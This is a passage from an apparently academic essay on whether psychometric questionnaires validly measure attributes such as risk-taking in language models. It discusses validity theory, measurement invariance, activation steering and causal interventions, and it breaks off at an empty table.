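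In practice, the two views are closer than this suggests, because users of a test usually need to know why it predicts. Shepard, following Cronbach, says that testers increasingly have to explain why a test predicts an outcome and why anyone should rely on that relationship. For example, if a little training lets low scorers catch up, it may be unwise to select people by their scores. For the separately trained models, the questionnaire predicts gambling only while developers keep giving models similar amounts of both kinds of training. Further fine-tuning on cautious talk would lower a model's ratings without changing its gambling. A follower of Messick who asked why the correlation held would discover this and trust the correlation much less.

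### Kane's arguments and the current standards

Messick's scheme is hard to apply because it covers so much. In the version of Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, the tester first writes down the argument that leads from the answers to the conclusion, with all its assumptions, and then checks whether it is complete and plausible. Take the rule that no model with an average above 4 on the financial items may trade. The argument for it might go like this:

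- The recorded numbers are the model's answers, and don't result from an odd prompt or a faulty script.
- The model would get about the same average on other financial items.
- Models with higher averages take larger risks when they trade.
- Clients are better off if the firm bars these models than if it does something else, such as capping the size of each trade.

Writing the argument out shows where it is weak. If models differ mainly in how much they favour high numbers, we can infer from their ratings how they would rate other items, but not how they would trade.

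Kane also evaluates interpretation and use separately. Support for an interpretation doesn't validate a use that rests on it, and a use can be unacceptable because of its consequences even when the interpretation is well supported. For example, we could reject the trading rule and still accept that the scores describe how models rate financial risks.

Messick found this approach helpful but warned that testers may leave something out of the argument they write down. He took an example from an earlier article by Kane about a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. None of the seven assumptions Kane had examined dealt with the scoring. A total score lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another, and it might be better to require a minimum in each. Messick offered his six aspects as a way to notice such gaps.

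The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish, follow Messick and Kane fairly closely. They define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of scores for the proposed uses of a test. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, quotes this definition but adds that no definition satisfies everyone in the debate. The 2014 edition describes five sources of evidence: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and consequences of testing. These are Messick's aspects with slightly different names, except that generalizability has no separate heading.

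### What AI researchers have borrowed

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to evaluating AI systems. They start with the claim somebody wants to make. The claim can be about a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook, or about a construct, such as reasoning. The further the claim goes beyond what the researchers measured, the more evidence it needs.

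Their main case study covers several claims that people might base on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They use only the evidence from the paper that introduced GPQA.

The narrowest claim is that a model can answer such multiple-choice questions accurately. The benchmark measures this directly, so the researcher mainly has to check that the questions cover the three subjects well and that the result holds in other settings. Experts wrote the questions, which helps, but their choice of topics may have left some subfields with too few questions.

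To support the broader claim that the model is good at answering scientific questions in general, GPQA scores have to predict performance on something other than GPQA. Salaudeen and colleagues count the comparison with human experts in the benchmark's favour, but nobody had shown that GPQA scores correlate with scores on real graduate exams.

The broadest claim is that the model has a general ability to reason. They find gaps throughout the evidence for it. It is unclear whether the questions cover the different parts of reasoning, the scores had not been compared with other tests of reasoning, and a high score might come from memorised facts. So a GPQA score can be good evidence for the first claim but poor evidence for this one.

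Salaudeen and colleagues' emphasis on claims is close to Messick's, but they reject his idea that construct validity includes all other forms of validity. They return to five forms (content, criterion, construct, external and consequential) and follow Lissitz and Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 that Messick's scheme undervalues practical usefulness. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores in college linear algebra, they may be valid for that purpose even if nobody can say what ability they measure. On this approach, a bank could use the risk questionnaire to predict a model's trading without deciding whether models have a risk-taking trait, though further fine-tuning could make those predictions unreliable.

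This framework keeps consequences as one of the five forms, although Messick had warned against treating "consequential validity" as a separate type. In the GPQA case study, Salaudeen and colleagues briefly raise the worry that people will read a high score as broad reasoning ability and replace human workers with unsuitable technology. Messick would have counted this harm too, because it comes from reading more into the score than the evidence supports. But the harm is hypothetical, and they don't report what has actually happened because of GPQA scores.

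Bean and colleagues examined what benchmark makers do in practice. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and natural language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model reduced these to 522. Then 29 experts read these, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

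Of these articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but about half of the definitions were contested. In 12.3% of the articles, all the tasks came from data that was easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some of them did. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it should.

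Two experts reading the same article agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), so small differences between these percentages mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. But 16.0% is low enough that neither problem is likely to change the conclusion.

Bean and colleagues cite a benchmark that compares models' output with established psychometric categories as an example of clear and widely agreed definitions. A causal realist would object that, even if psychologists agree on what a category means for people, their agreement doesn't show that models differ in any corresponding attribute, or that such an attribute produces the output.

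The review ends with eight recommendations and a checklist, which cover most of Messick's aspects but almost entirely omit consequences. The recommendations include defining the phenomenon, measuring only that phenomenon, choosing representative tasks, and comparing the results with those of similar benchmarks. Bean and colleagues cite Messick's late article "Test Validity: A Matter of Consequence", and they give misdirected research and badly founded policy as reasons to care about validity. But no item on the checklist covers what happens when people act on the scores. The nearest item is justifying the benchmark's relevance with real-world applications. Researchers could complete the whole checklist without considering who will use the benchmark to choose a model, or what developers will do to score well.

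### When is the evidence enough?

If validity covers the meaning of scores, their usefulness, the values behind them and the effects of using them, it is hard to see when anyone could call a test valid. Shepard agrees with the substance of Messick's theory but makes a version of this complaint. Messick's 1989 chapter runs to about a hundred dense pages, and in it he warns that validation never ends. She thinks this gives test makers permission to stop wherever they like. In their manuals, they mention a bit of every kind of evidence without weighing it. And because consequences come last in Messick's scheme, most investigations never get to them. Shepard would start by asking what a testing practice is claimed to achieve, then gather the evidence that bears on that claim.

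Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, thinks the trouble lies in the concept itself. He argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for an interpretation of scores and the support for a use of them. But Messick (1986) had insisted, in *The Once and Future Issues of Validity*, that the meaning and the usefulness of score-based inferences are inseparable. Suppose we had excellent evidence that the questionnaire measures risk-taking in models, and equally good evidence that selecting models by it harms clients. It is unclear what we would learn from a single overall verdict in this case, and Kane's two verdicts are more useful.

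Messick reasonably held that validation has no end point. "Validity is a matter of degree, not all or none", he wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), and new findings can raise or lower it. Borsboom's definition gives a yes-or-no answer, but that isn't always more informative, since an item that barely reflects risk-taking can still count as valid.

Support comes in degrees, but Messick's view doesn't specify how much a bank needs or how to combine the aspects of validity, for example whether good generalizability makes up for a missing process theory. Borsboom's doubt about weighing bias against noise applies here too.

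Salaudeen and colleagues suggest basing the threshold for evidence on the decision being made. The people responsible should settle in advance how much risk they will accept, demand stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm, and record their reasons. The same evidence can be enough for a puzzle game but not for medical triage. This approach works for deciding whether Model B may trade, but less well for deciding whether B's 4.1 reflects risk-taking, because that answer doesn't depend on how much money is at stake.

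## Whether a language model has the attribute at all

Model B's score of 4.1 can reflect risk-taking only if Model B has that attribute. If models don't have it, then on Borsboom's view no questionnaire is a valid test of it, however well the ratings predict trading. A follower of Messick can leave open for now whether models have the attribute and keep weighing the evidence for an interpretation of the scores.

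Either way, it helps to know what the attribute would be a property of. A language model has weights, activations and, in each conversation, a character it plays. "Model B's risk-taking" could refer to a property of any of these.

### What an attribute of a model could be

Suppose risk-taking is a direction in activation space. Let h be the residual stream at some layer for a given token, and let v be a unit vector that points from cautious to reckless. The amount of risk-taking at that token is then h·v, which is how far h extends along v. This value changes across tokens and prompts, so a researcher can compare one model's risk-taking at different moments. Comparing two models this way is harder because separate training gives them different activation spaces, perhaps with different numbers of dimensions, so a value of 3 in one has no fixed relation to a value of 3 in the other.

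Alternatively, risk-taking could be a disposition that comes with the weights, defined as how much danger the model accepts on average over a wide range of situations. This stays constant as long as the weights do, so it can differ only between models, or between versions of one model before and after fine-tuning. This definition suits the comparison of A with B, but it requires deciding which situations to average over, since a model might take few risks with files but many with money. Studying how the disposition varies also requires a suitable sample of models. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which derive from a few pretrained ones. Such a sample is closer to a few very large groups of related models than to 4,500 independent ones.

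The attribute could also belong to the persona, the character a model plays in one conversation. The prompts "You are a cautious investor" and "You are a stuntman" will probably produce different ratings from the same weights, in which case the attribute varies between personas of one model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) mentions a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a Big Five test stayed stable when it was tested every two weeks for about four months, but prompts that assigned the model a different personality shifted its scores. The stable scores may therefore describe only the model's default persona.

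These could all be parts of one account. The weights might determine how far the activations extend along v under the default persona, and a new prompt might shift those activations. But researchers still have to say which property they mean, because evidence about one may not apply to another. Borsboom and colleagues similarly argued in 2003 that a latent variable that explains differences between people need not describe a cause that operates within any one of them. Among language models, for example, those trained more heavily might be both more cautious and better at arithmetic, but making one model more cautious wouldn't improve its arithmetic.

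### Defining a construct by its network

Some researchers prefer not to start by asking whether the attribute exists. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the causal account, Messick and Kane's account, and Cronbach and Meehl's older one. He focuses mainly on capabilities such as reasoning and recommends returning to Cronbach and Meehl's account.

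He objects that the causal account requires too much. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He thinks the burden of proof is on the causal realist, and he considers three replies.

A realist could appeal to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a model's output. Freiesleben answers that this research has mostly explained narrow behaviours, and he gives the examples of facts about places such as Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, and addition.

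A realist could also accept that models have no such attributes and conclude that benchmarks don't measure any. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because people find words like "reasoning" useful for describing and predicting what models do. But Borsboom didn't ask anyone to give up useful scores, so a realist can treat a reasoning benchmark like the Minnesota inventory and keep using it for prediction.

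Finally, a realist could identify the capability with the behaviour itself. This is close to the cartoon reading, on which Donald Duck's aggression is just how aggressively he behaves on average across all his films. Freiesleben replies that behaviours don't generally cause one another. A model that does well on reasoning tasks may also do well on questions about what other people believe, but its answers to the first don't cause its answers to the second. Without causes, only statistical relations between behaviours remain, and the causal account turns into the network account. The cartoon reading therefore meets condition (a) but not condition (b).

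Freiesleben complains that Messick and Kane give researchers too little help in saying what a construct means. Both concentrate on what people may infer from scores, and Kane says that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network to support them. The complaint seems fairer to Kane than to Messick, whose content and external aspects already cover a good part of what goes into a network. Freiesleben also accepts that the three accounts can complement each other, so his disagreement with Messick is largely about where to begin.

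In Cronbach and Meehl's networks, some laws relate observations to each other, and others relate a construct to observations or to other constructs. At least some laws must involve observations, since otherwise the network could never turn out to be wrong.

Their model for this is the measurement of temperature. People started from the feeling of hot and cold, then found that mercury expands in a regular way when heated, and later explained the expansion with a theory of moving molecules. By then nobody would have corrected a thermometer just because the room felt warmer than its reading. Psychologists could likewise start with a rough idea of risk-taking and improve the idea and the test together.

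A small network for risk-taking in models might include four claims. Models with more risk-taking give higher ratings to dangerous activities but not to harmless ones, and they turn over more cards in a gambling task. Models have less of it when the prompt describes a cautious person, and it is unrelated to how well they do arithmetic. "Risk-taking" then means whatever fits all four claims.

Freiesleben turns the idea into a procedure with four steps, using reasoning as his example:

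1. Specify the network. The researcher lists the tasks that make up the capability, gives each a weight, and says how the capability relates to others. Freiesleben borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities in the middle and a general factor at the top. Reasoning is one of the broad capabilities. It includes tasks such as continuing sequences and judging syllogisms, and it should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.
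2. Build a benchmark for each task and check it. One item might ask for the number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The items should represent the task well, and the models shouldn't have seen them in training. Two independent benchmarks for the same task should agree. If people want to use the scores to predict something, such as how well a model fills in tax forms, the scores should predict it.
3. Compute each model's reasoning score as the weighted average of its task scores. Then check, over many models, whether the correlations with working memory and emotional intelligence are as expected.
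4. If they aren't, find out whether the benchmarks or the network should change. If they are, the benchmark measures reasoning relative to this network.

The first step is easier for reasoning than for risk-taking. Blais and Weber found that risk-taking varies far more within a person across areas of life than between people, so even human risk-taking may not have a settled network to borrow. Freiesleben admits that a human theory may not fit models, but he would still begin with one because people will interpret a word like "reasoning" as they would for a person.

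The fourth step is the hardest. Lin describes simulations of Milgram's experiment, in which an authority tells the participant to give electric shocks to a "learner". Models prompted to be very agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models without a personality prompt. This result conflicts with any network that links agreeableness to obedience. Perhaps the prompt didn't make the models agreeable, or perhaps it did and agreeable models care more about the learner than about the authority. Freiesleben would usually suspect the measurements first, because benchmark design is still immature. But he also says that revising the network changes what a word like "agreeable" means. A researcher who keeps revising the network can always make it match the results, but then the claim that models are agreeable becomes very hard to refute.

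### Can a network pick out one attribute?

Borsboom objects that psychologists' networks are too thin to single out one attribute and that correlations are never enough. Freiesleben replies by pointing to work with language models in which researchers describe the meaning of terms by their relations to other terms. He also thinks that thin networks are a practical problem, because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests. Running another benchmark on the same language models is easy. He adds that if there are causes behind the scores, they should produce systematic correlations, so a match with the network is at least necessary. If there are none, a match still partly justifies using the human vocabulary.

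The point about word meanings doesn't help much here, because even if we can locate "loneliness" by its relations to other words, a model may have no property that corresponds to it.

The argument that data are easy to collect is stronger, but more data don't help if they all share the same flaw. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers claim that it measures general intelligence because its scores correlate with those of other intelligence benchmarks. The scores on all these benchmarks might instead reflect how much computing power went into training each model. Suppose each benchmark's scores have variance 1 and equal 0.8 times the model's standardised training compute plus independent noise. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.8² = 0.64. Ten benchmarks give 45 correlations of this size, and adding ten more benchmarks would only produce more of them.

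The third step gives some protection, because the researcher would notice that a test of emotional intelligence also correlated at 0.64 with reasoning, where the network predicts no correlation. But she could conclude either that the test is bad or that the two capabilities go together in models. To find out whether compute produced the scores, she would have to compare models with equal compute or vary the compute.

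Few psychologists have done even the correlational part thoroughly. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that most researchers use the term "construct validity" without testing their measures against a nomological network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, thinks the idea of such a network may work as philosophy but doesn't give researchers a usable method. Freiesleben's procedure partly provides one by borrowing checks that psychologists developed for the purpose.

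A network is also useful to a causal realist. A researcher who has written down the four claims about risk-taking knows which effects to look for, and without them she wouldn't know when she had found the attribute. But a thousand models could satisfy all four claims even if no single property of the models caused them to.

### The ontological error

Sühr and colleagues object more strongly to giving human tests to models. They imagine strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of 0 that the robot had died. They call it an ontological error to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait without first showing that the test works for models.

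A personality test that is valid for people may not be valid for language models, for two reasons. Test makers choose and calibrate items on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and the items may relate to the trait differently in models. The construct itself may also not apply to models. Psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave, and nobody has established that models have feelings that differ in this way.

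A human-looking score is weak evidence that a language model has a personality. On a 1-to-5 personality test, average human trait scores in one sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A model that answers 5 to every item would average 3 if half the items were reverse-scored, because its 5s on those items would count as 1s. Sühr and colleagues therefore want tests that the claim "models have personality" could easily fail.

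One such test is measurement invariance. Let X be the answers to a questionnaire, ξ the attribute, and g a group of respondents. The questionnaire is invariant for this group if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level y of the attribute, where F is the distribution of answers. In other words, once we know how much of the attribute a respondent has, learning which group they belong to tells us nothing more about how they will answer.

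In the earlier made-up example, the sky-diving item had an intercept of 3 and a loading of 1.2. Suppose these values hold for people, but models have an intercept of 4 because they tend to choose higher numbers. A model with average risk-taking (ξ = 0) will then average 4 on the item. A person would need ξ = (4 − 3)/1.2 ≈ 0.83 to do the same. Anyone who compares the raw ratings will think the model takes more risks than the average person.

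Equal loadings alone don't prevent this. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026), comparing the average scores of humans and models also requires equal intercepts, or equal thresholds between answer options if the answers are ordered categories. Lin adds that comparisons between models may need the same check. So the 1.7-point gap between Models A and B could come from different intercepts, even if both models have risk-taking and it affects their questionnaire scores.

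### What the factor loadings show

In an appendix, Sühr and colleagues work through one item from a Big Five test: "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". It should reflect open-mindedness and not much else. They took loadings for 470 people from the test's makers. Then they gave the whole test to an older version of GPT-4 100 times and estimated the loadings from its answers:

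| Trait | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Squaring one of these standardised loadings gives the share of the item's variance that the trait accounts for. Open-mindedness accounts for 36% (0.60²) of the item's variance in people but only about 6% in GPT-4. None of GPT-4's loadings reaches 0.3, the usual minimum for saying that an item reflects a trait.

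This example covers one item and one model, and Sühr and colleagues offer it as an illustration. They had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time. They also used principal components analysis, so Borsboom's criticism of the Big Five applies here too.

If open-mindedness is a disposition that comes with the weights, GPT-4 had the same amount of it in all 100 runs. It therefore couldn't explain any differences between the runs, and its loading would be undefined rather than low. The analysis would be like giving one person the test 100 times, erasing their memory after each, and looking for personality traits in the differences between their answers. GPT-4's runs differed because tokens were sampled randomly, and the effect could build up because each prompt contained the model's earlier answers.

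The comparison makes more sense if each run counts as a separate respondent, perhaps with a slightly different persona. Sühr and colleagues treat the runs this way, though they call this disputable. They also report that invariance between humans and models didn't appear in other set-ups either, where variation came from assigning personas or randomising the first answer. Those results are better evidence, at least if the attribute belongs to personas.

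### Failing invariance without lacking the attribute

Even a convincing failure of invariance wouldn't show that models lack the attribute, because invariance can fail for other reasons. The items may work differently in the two groups. If "inventive" suggests art to one group of people and household repairs to another, its loadings may differ even though both groups have open-mindedness. A response bias may also add variation in one group, as Meyer and colleagues found for models. Or the attribute may have a different structure in models, for example if what we call open-mindedness consists of two unrelated dispositions.

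Lin uses a clinical thermometer to show that a steady reading can be useless. In boiling water, it stays at its maximum, around 107°F. The example also bears on whether a language model has an attribute, because the water has a temperature even though the thermometer can't measure it. Likewise, a test that works for people could fail to measure an attribute that a model has.

Passing the test wouldn't show that the attribute exists either. Two groups of coin tossers would pass it, although neither group has any coin-tossing ability.

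Sühr and colleagues accept most of this. They write that nobody can prove that models lack personality, and that without invariance either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, "if it exists at all". They add that it doesn't matter which explanation is right, because we can't use the item either way. That is true for someone who wants to use the human test, but which explanation is right matters a lot to someone deciding whether to write a better one. "Ontological error" is a slightly misleading name, because the mistake they describe is drawing a conclusion without the evidence for it, and the conclusion might still be true.

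Sühr and colleagues reasonably suggest that better evidence would resemble the research on working memory. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that people have a working memory distinct from short-term memory, and it took decades of experiments to establish that the two are connected but separate. Sühr and colleagues expect progress on attributes of models to be similarly slow, although experimenters can intervene on models much more freely than on people.

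### Computational analogs

Lin also rejects the assumption that human tests carry over, but he is more optimistic about rebuilding the constructs. His framework combines the five sources of evidence from Messick and the *Standards* with Borsboom's reminder that good statistics don't show what a score refers to. If a model endorses "I worry about the future", that answer may fit its other answers well. But human anxiety presupposes a lasting self that has a future and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that models have these.

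Lin combines this with the standards psychologists use for experiments, such as ruling out other explanations of an effect. How much evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. Using a model to sort texts requires the least. Describing the model's own behaviour in psychological terms requires more, claiming that it simulates people requires more still, and claiming that it works as the human mind does requires the most.

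He proposes replacing human constructs with computational analogs, which keep the theoretical role of a psychological construct but allow for a different mechanism. An analog of anxiety might show up as more expressions of uncertainty, more negative language and hesitant responses. An analog of introspection would be a model's capacity to monitor, control and accurately report its own activations.

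For risk-taking, the role might be to make a model accept more danger for the same expected gain. Instead of using questions about sky-diving, a test of the analog could measure, for example, whether the model runs a script it hasn't read to finish sooner. If human questionnaires give incoherent results and tests like this give coherent ones, the questionnaires were probably the problem. Lin cites some results of this kind. When Ye and colleagues inferred models' values from free text instead of questionnaire answers, the values largely matched the pattern that psychologists expect from people. Lin concludes that when results lack the expected structure, the method may be unsuitable rather than the construct absent.

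The idea is attractive, but Lin's examples differ in quality. His analog of introspection describes something a system can do, while his analog of anxiety is mostly a list of symptoms. A model could produce all of them just because its developer trained it to sound tentative. Lin seems aware of this, since one of his open questions is what would show that an analog preserves the explanatory structure of the original and doesn't merely relabel patterns in text.

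Lin's workflow is also less demanding than Borsboom's definition, although he endorses its two conditions. If a study uses a psychological construct to describe a model's behaviour, he requires behavioural evidence about how the model produces its answers. He requires interventions on the mechanism only for claims that a model works like a human mind. But a researcher who says that a score measures risk-taking in Model B is already making a causal claim in Borsboom's sense, whether or not B resembles a person. She could pass every check in Lin's workflow without testing that claim directly.

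### Representing an attribute and having it

Freiesleben said that interpretability had mostly explained narrow behaviours. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for something much broader. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, with 16 subscales for attributes such as empathy, loneliness and satisfaction with life. They gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer the others as that student would.

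They did this with 14 model variants from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half were base models, which have had only their initial training on text, and half were instruct models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions.

Larger models reproduced the pattern of correlations between subscales better, but they exaggerated it. Hsu and colleagues measured the exaggeration by the slope relating the models' correlations to the students', where 1 means no exaggeration. The slope ranged from about 0.5 in the smallest models to 1.53 in the largest instruct model.

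Next they looked for the same pattern in the activations. For each subscale, they wrote prompts describing someone with the highest possible answers on that subscale, and others with the lowest, with all other answers random. Subtracting the average activations gave one direction per subscale:

d_k = (average h for high answers) − (average h for low answers)

If lonely students tend to be less satisfied with life, the directions for loneliness and satisfaction should point roughly opposite ways. For each of the 120 pairs of the 16 subscales, Hsu and colleagues compared the cosine of the angle between the two directions with the correlation between the two subscales among the students. The correlation between these two lists of 120 numbers is called a Mantel correlation.

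The match reached 0.66 in the largest Qwen instruct model and 0.37 in the largest Llama instruct model, but no base model exceeded 0.14. Similar wording in the questionnaires doesn't seem to explain the match, since controlling for it barely changed the results. In small models the values were close to zero, but the directions were also unreliable, so the low values could be due to a failure of the method.

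The 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model had a Mantel correlation of only 0.13, yet its answers exaggerated the human correlations with a slope of 1.28. Probes also recovered the relevant information from the activations of the base models tested. So a model can apparently do the task without its directions being arranged in the human pattern, at least as far as this method can detect.

Hsu and colleagues therefore distinguish between information that a probe can decode, directions arranged like the human correlations, and directions that affect the answers. They state that they haven't shown that the model's answers about a student depend on these directions (mediation). They tried steering, but called it exploratory. In one run, the effects modestly matched the human pattern (a correlation of 0.28). In another, which used directions found by a different method, the match was weaker and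 could have been due to chance.

This makes Freiesleben's claim about what researchers have found inside models look dated. Sixteen psychological subscales cover more than a narrow behaviour, and Hsu and colleagues cite other work from 2025 and 2026 that probed and intervened on affect, personality and moral concepts. Kocielnik and colleagues have steered models on risk-taking. But Freiesleben asked for robust mappings between internal structures and complex capabilities. A geometric pattern with no demonstrated effect on the answers isn't such a mapping, and loneliness isn't a capability like reasoning.

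Even proof of mediation would not settle whether a model has an attribute, because representing an attribute is different from having it. Hsu and colleagues write that a model without an internal representation would be an imitator and not a system that "has" the structure. But the loneliness in their experiment belongs to the student in the prompt. Similarly, a novelist may know exactly how reckless each of her characters is without being reckless herself.

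For Model B to have the attribute of risk-taking, something in B would have to affect the risks that B itself takes. Suppose B reads about a reckless mountaineer and then has to invest a client's savings. If its activations move along v during the story but B invests as it always does, v represents the mountaineer's recklessness. But if B buys riskier shares the further its activations extend along v, when the prompt contains no reckless character, we have some reason to say that the recklessness is B's.

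The distinction between having an attribute and representing it is less sharp if the attribute belongs to a persona. Perhaps a model always plays some character, including when it answers as a helpful assistant, and acts on its representation of that character. If so, being a risk-taker would be a special case of representing risk-taking, in which the model represents the character it is playing as a risk-taker and this representation controls its choices. The same direction v could then affect both the model's own choices and its answers about other people. To test this, a researcher would have to move the activations along v and see whether both change.

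## What an intervention must show to count as validity evidence

Moving a model's activations along v to see what changes is an intervention, which seems to be what a causal realist needs. Condition (b) requires that differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. On the interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The test would then be to raise the model's risk-taking, give it the questionnaire again, and see whether its score goes up.

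Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, draws from this account the minimal requirement that a score is a valid measure of something only if that thing is among the score's causes. He expects both critics and defenders of psychological measurement to accept this requirement, but he thinks psychologists usually have no good reason to assume that their own measures meet it.

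A researcher who studies language models seems better placed than one who studies people. She can give a model the questionnaire, add a steering vector at a chosen dose, and give it the same questionnaire again with the same prompt and weights. She can then remove the vector to get the original model back. This lets her observe both the answer the model gave and the answer it would have given at that moment with more appetite for risk, which is impossible with a person.

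Sühr and colleagues count such "counterfactual interventions" among the advantages of machine learning over psychology. In their examples, a researcher changes the answer options or their order and sees how the same model responds, or trains all models on the test task so that none is better prepared. These interventions can expose construct-irrelevant variance, but they don't change the model's risk-taking. To test condition (b), we need a way to change the attribute and some reason to believe that we have changed it.

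### Psychologists intervene on people too

Interventions can also provide validity evidence for tests of people. In a mood induction, participants watch a sad film or recall a bad memory, and a valid sadness questionnaire should then give higher scores. Personality is harder to change, but Stieger and colleagues reported in 2021 that three months of coaching by smartphone app had shifted people's trait scores in the direction they wanted. Friends and relatives also noticed some of the changes.

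It is hard to know what such a procedure changed. The main distinction in Eronen (2020), *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, is between psychological and non-psychological causes. An experimenter can control which drug people take or which pictures they see. But according to Eronen and Bringmann (2021), *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, she can reach thoughts and feelings only indirectly, through instructions and other stimuli, which are rarely precise enough to change just one thing. For example, nobody can currently make people feel less in control without also affecting their motivation, attention or anxiety. An intervention like this is fat-handed, meaning that it changes other variables besides its target, so we can't attribute its effect to the target alone.

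Their main example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource. In these experiments, people first do something that takes self-control, such as resisting cookies, and then another task that does, such as a difficult puzzle. If they do worse on the puzzle, then according to the theory they have used up the resource. But resisting cookies may also make people angry, or less willing to try.

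Hundreds of studies seemed to support the theory that self-control can be depleted, but a replication across many laboratories then found an effect close to zero (0.04 standard deviations). Wimmer and colleagues later examined one of the most widely used depletion tasks, in which people cross out letters according to complicated rules, and found no evidence that it affected self-control. Nobody had validated the manipulation, so researchers could spend years arguing about the outcome without knowing whether they had changed the cause.

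Eronen mentions two further problems. Psychological interventions are usually soft, meaning they push a variable in some direction without fixing its value. And psychologists mostly find causal effects in groups, so they can't infer from these what would happen to a particular person.

Two things are new when the respondent is a language model. A researcher can return it to exactly the same state, and she can act on its internal states directly rather than through the text it reads. She can also look for side effects in the rest of the activations, whereas a psychologist mostly has to look for them with more questionnaires. Running a questionnaire ten thousand times in a day is only a convenience, because a psychologist with enough money and patience could also run a large randomised trial.

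However, the researcher can know exactly how much of the vector she added, such as two standard deviations, without knowing whether it represents risk-taking, a preference for the number 7, or both.

### Woodward's four conditions

The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock proposed conditions for when a change to X can show that X causes Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four. In plain words, with I for the intervention:

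1. I alone determines the value of X, and whatever used to determine it no longer does.
2. I doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. I isn't itself the result of something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except for those on the path from I through X to Y.

Here X is risk-taking, Y is the questionnaire score, and I is the steering vector or the extra training.

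Ordinary steering breaks condition 1. It adds d·s·v to the residual stream, so the prompt still affects how far the activations extend along v. This makes steering a soft intervention. A researcher who wants to set the value can first remove whatever the model has along v and then put in a fixed amount c:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + c·v

h′·v now equals c for any prompt, at least at that layer. She can compare the steered and unsteered model on the same prompt, which makes the softness less of a problem.

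Experiments on models do well on condition 3 because the researcher chooses the dose herself, so nothing about the model or the prompt determines it. This advantage disappears if she compares models that different companies have already fine-tuned. A company that wants a careful assistant may train it on careful choices and also discourage extreme answers of any kind, and the assistant's low ratings could come from either.

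Conditions 2 and 4 are much harder to meet. Eronen and Bringmann give the example of a pill with a second ingredient that helps patients recover, so a trial of the pill can't show whether the intended drug works. A steering vector can easily have the same problem. If the researcher built it by contrasting descriptions of reckless and careful people, the descriptions probably also differed in how often they mentioned sky-diving, how excited they sounded and how many strong words they used. All of these differences get averaged into the vector. Training sets can be confounded too. If the risky option in every example also has the bigger number next to it, the model may learn to choose the bigger number.

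This reasoning can also be circular. To know that the vector meets these conditions, the researcher has to know that it raises risk-taking, but her test for risk-taking is the questionnaire she wanted to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reasonable answer for causes in general, which is that we can use some causal knowledge to gain more as long as we don't assume anything about the relation we are investigating. So the evidence that v raises risk-taking must come from something other than the questionnaire, such as gambling tasks. She shows very little if she instead picks the layer and dose that change the questionnaire scores most, and then reports that steering changes the scores.

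Even a vector without side effects can be ambiguous if the attribute has several parts. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* uses the example of total cholesterol. Two people can have the same total but different amounts of HDL and LDL. HDL protects against heart disease while LDL does the opposite, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which one rises. Similarly, we could make a model take more risks by making it care less about losses or by making it think losses are unlikely. We earlier defined the attribute as only tolerance of perceived danger, so the second method would raise the ratings without changing that tolerance.

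### A worked example

Suppose that a model's questionnaire score S and its behaviour B, the number of cards it turns over in a gambling task, depend on two properties:

S = 2 + 0.6A + 0.9W

B = 10 + 4A

In these equations A and B stand for the attribute and the behaviour, not for Models A and B. A is risk-taking. W is overlap with the questionnaire's wording, meaning how strongly phrases such as "extremely likely" fit the model's current activations and draw it towards high numbers, whatever risks it would actually take. The coefficients are invented. Here is what three steering vectors would do:

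| What the vector raises | Change in S | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
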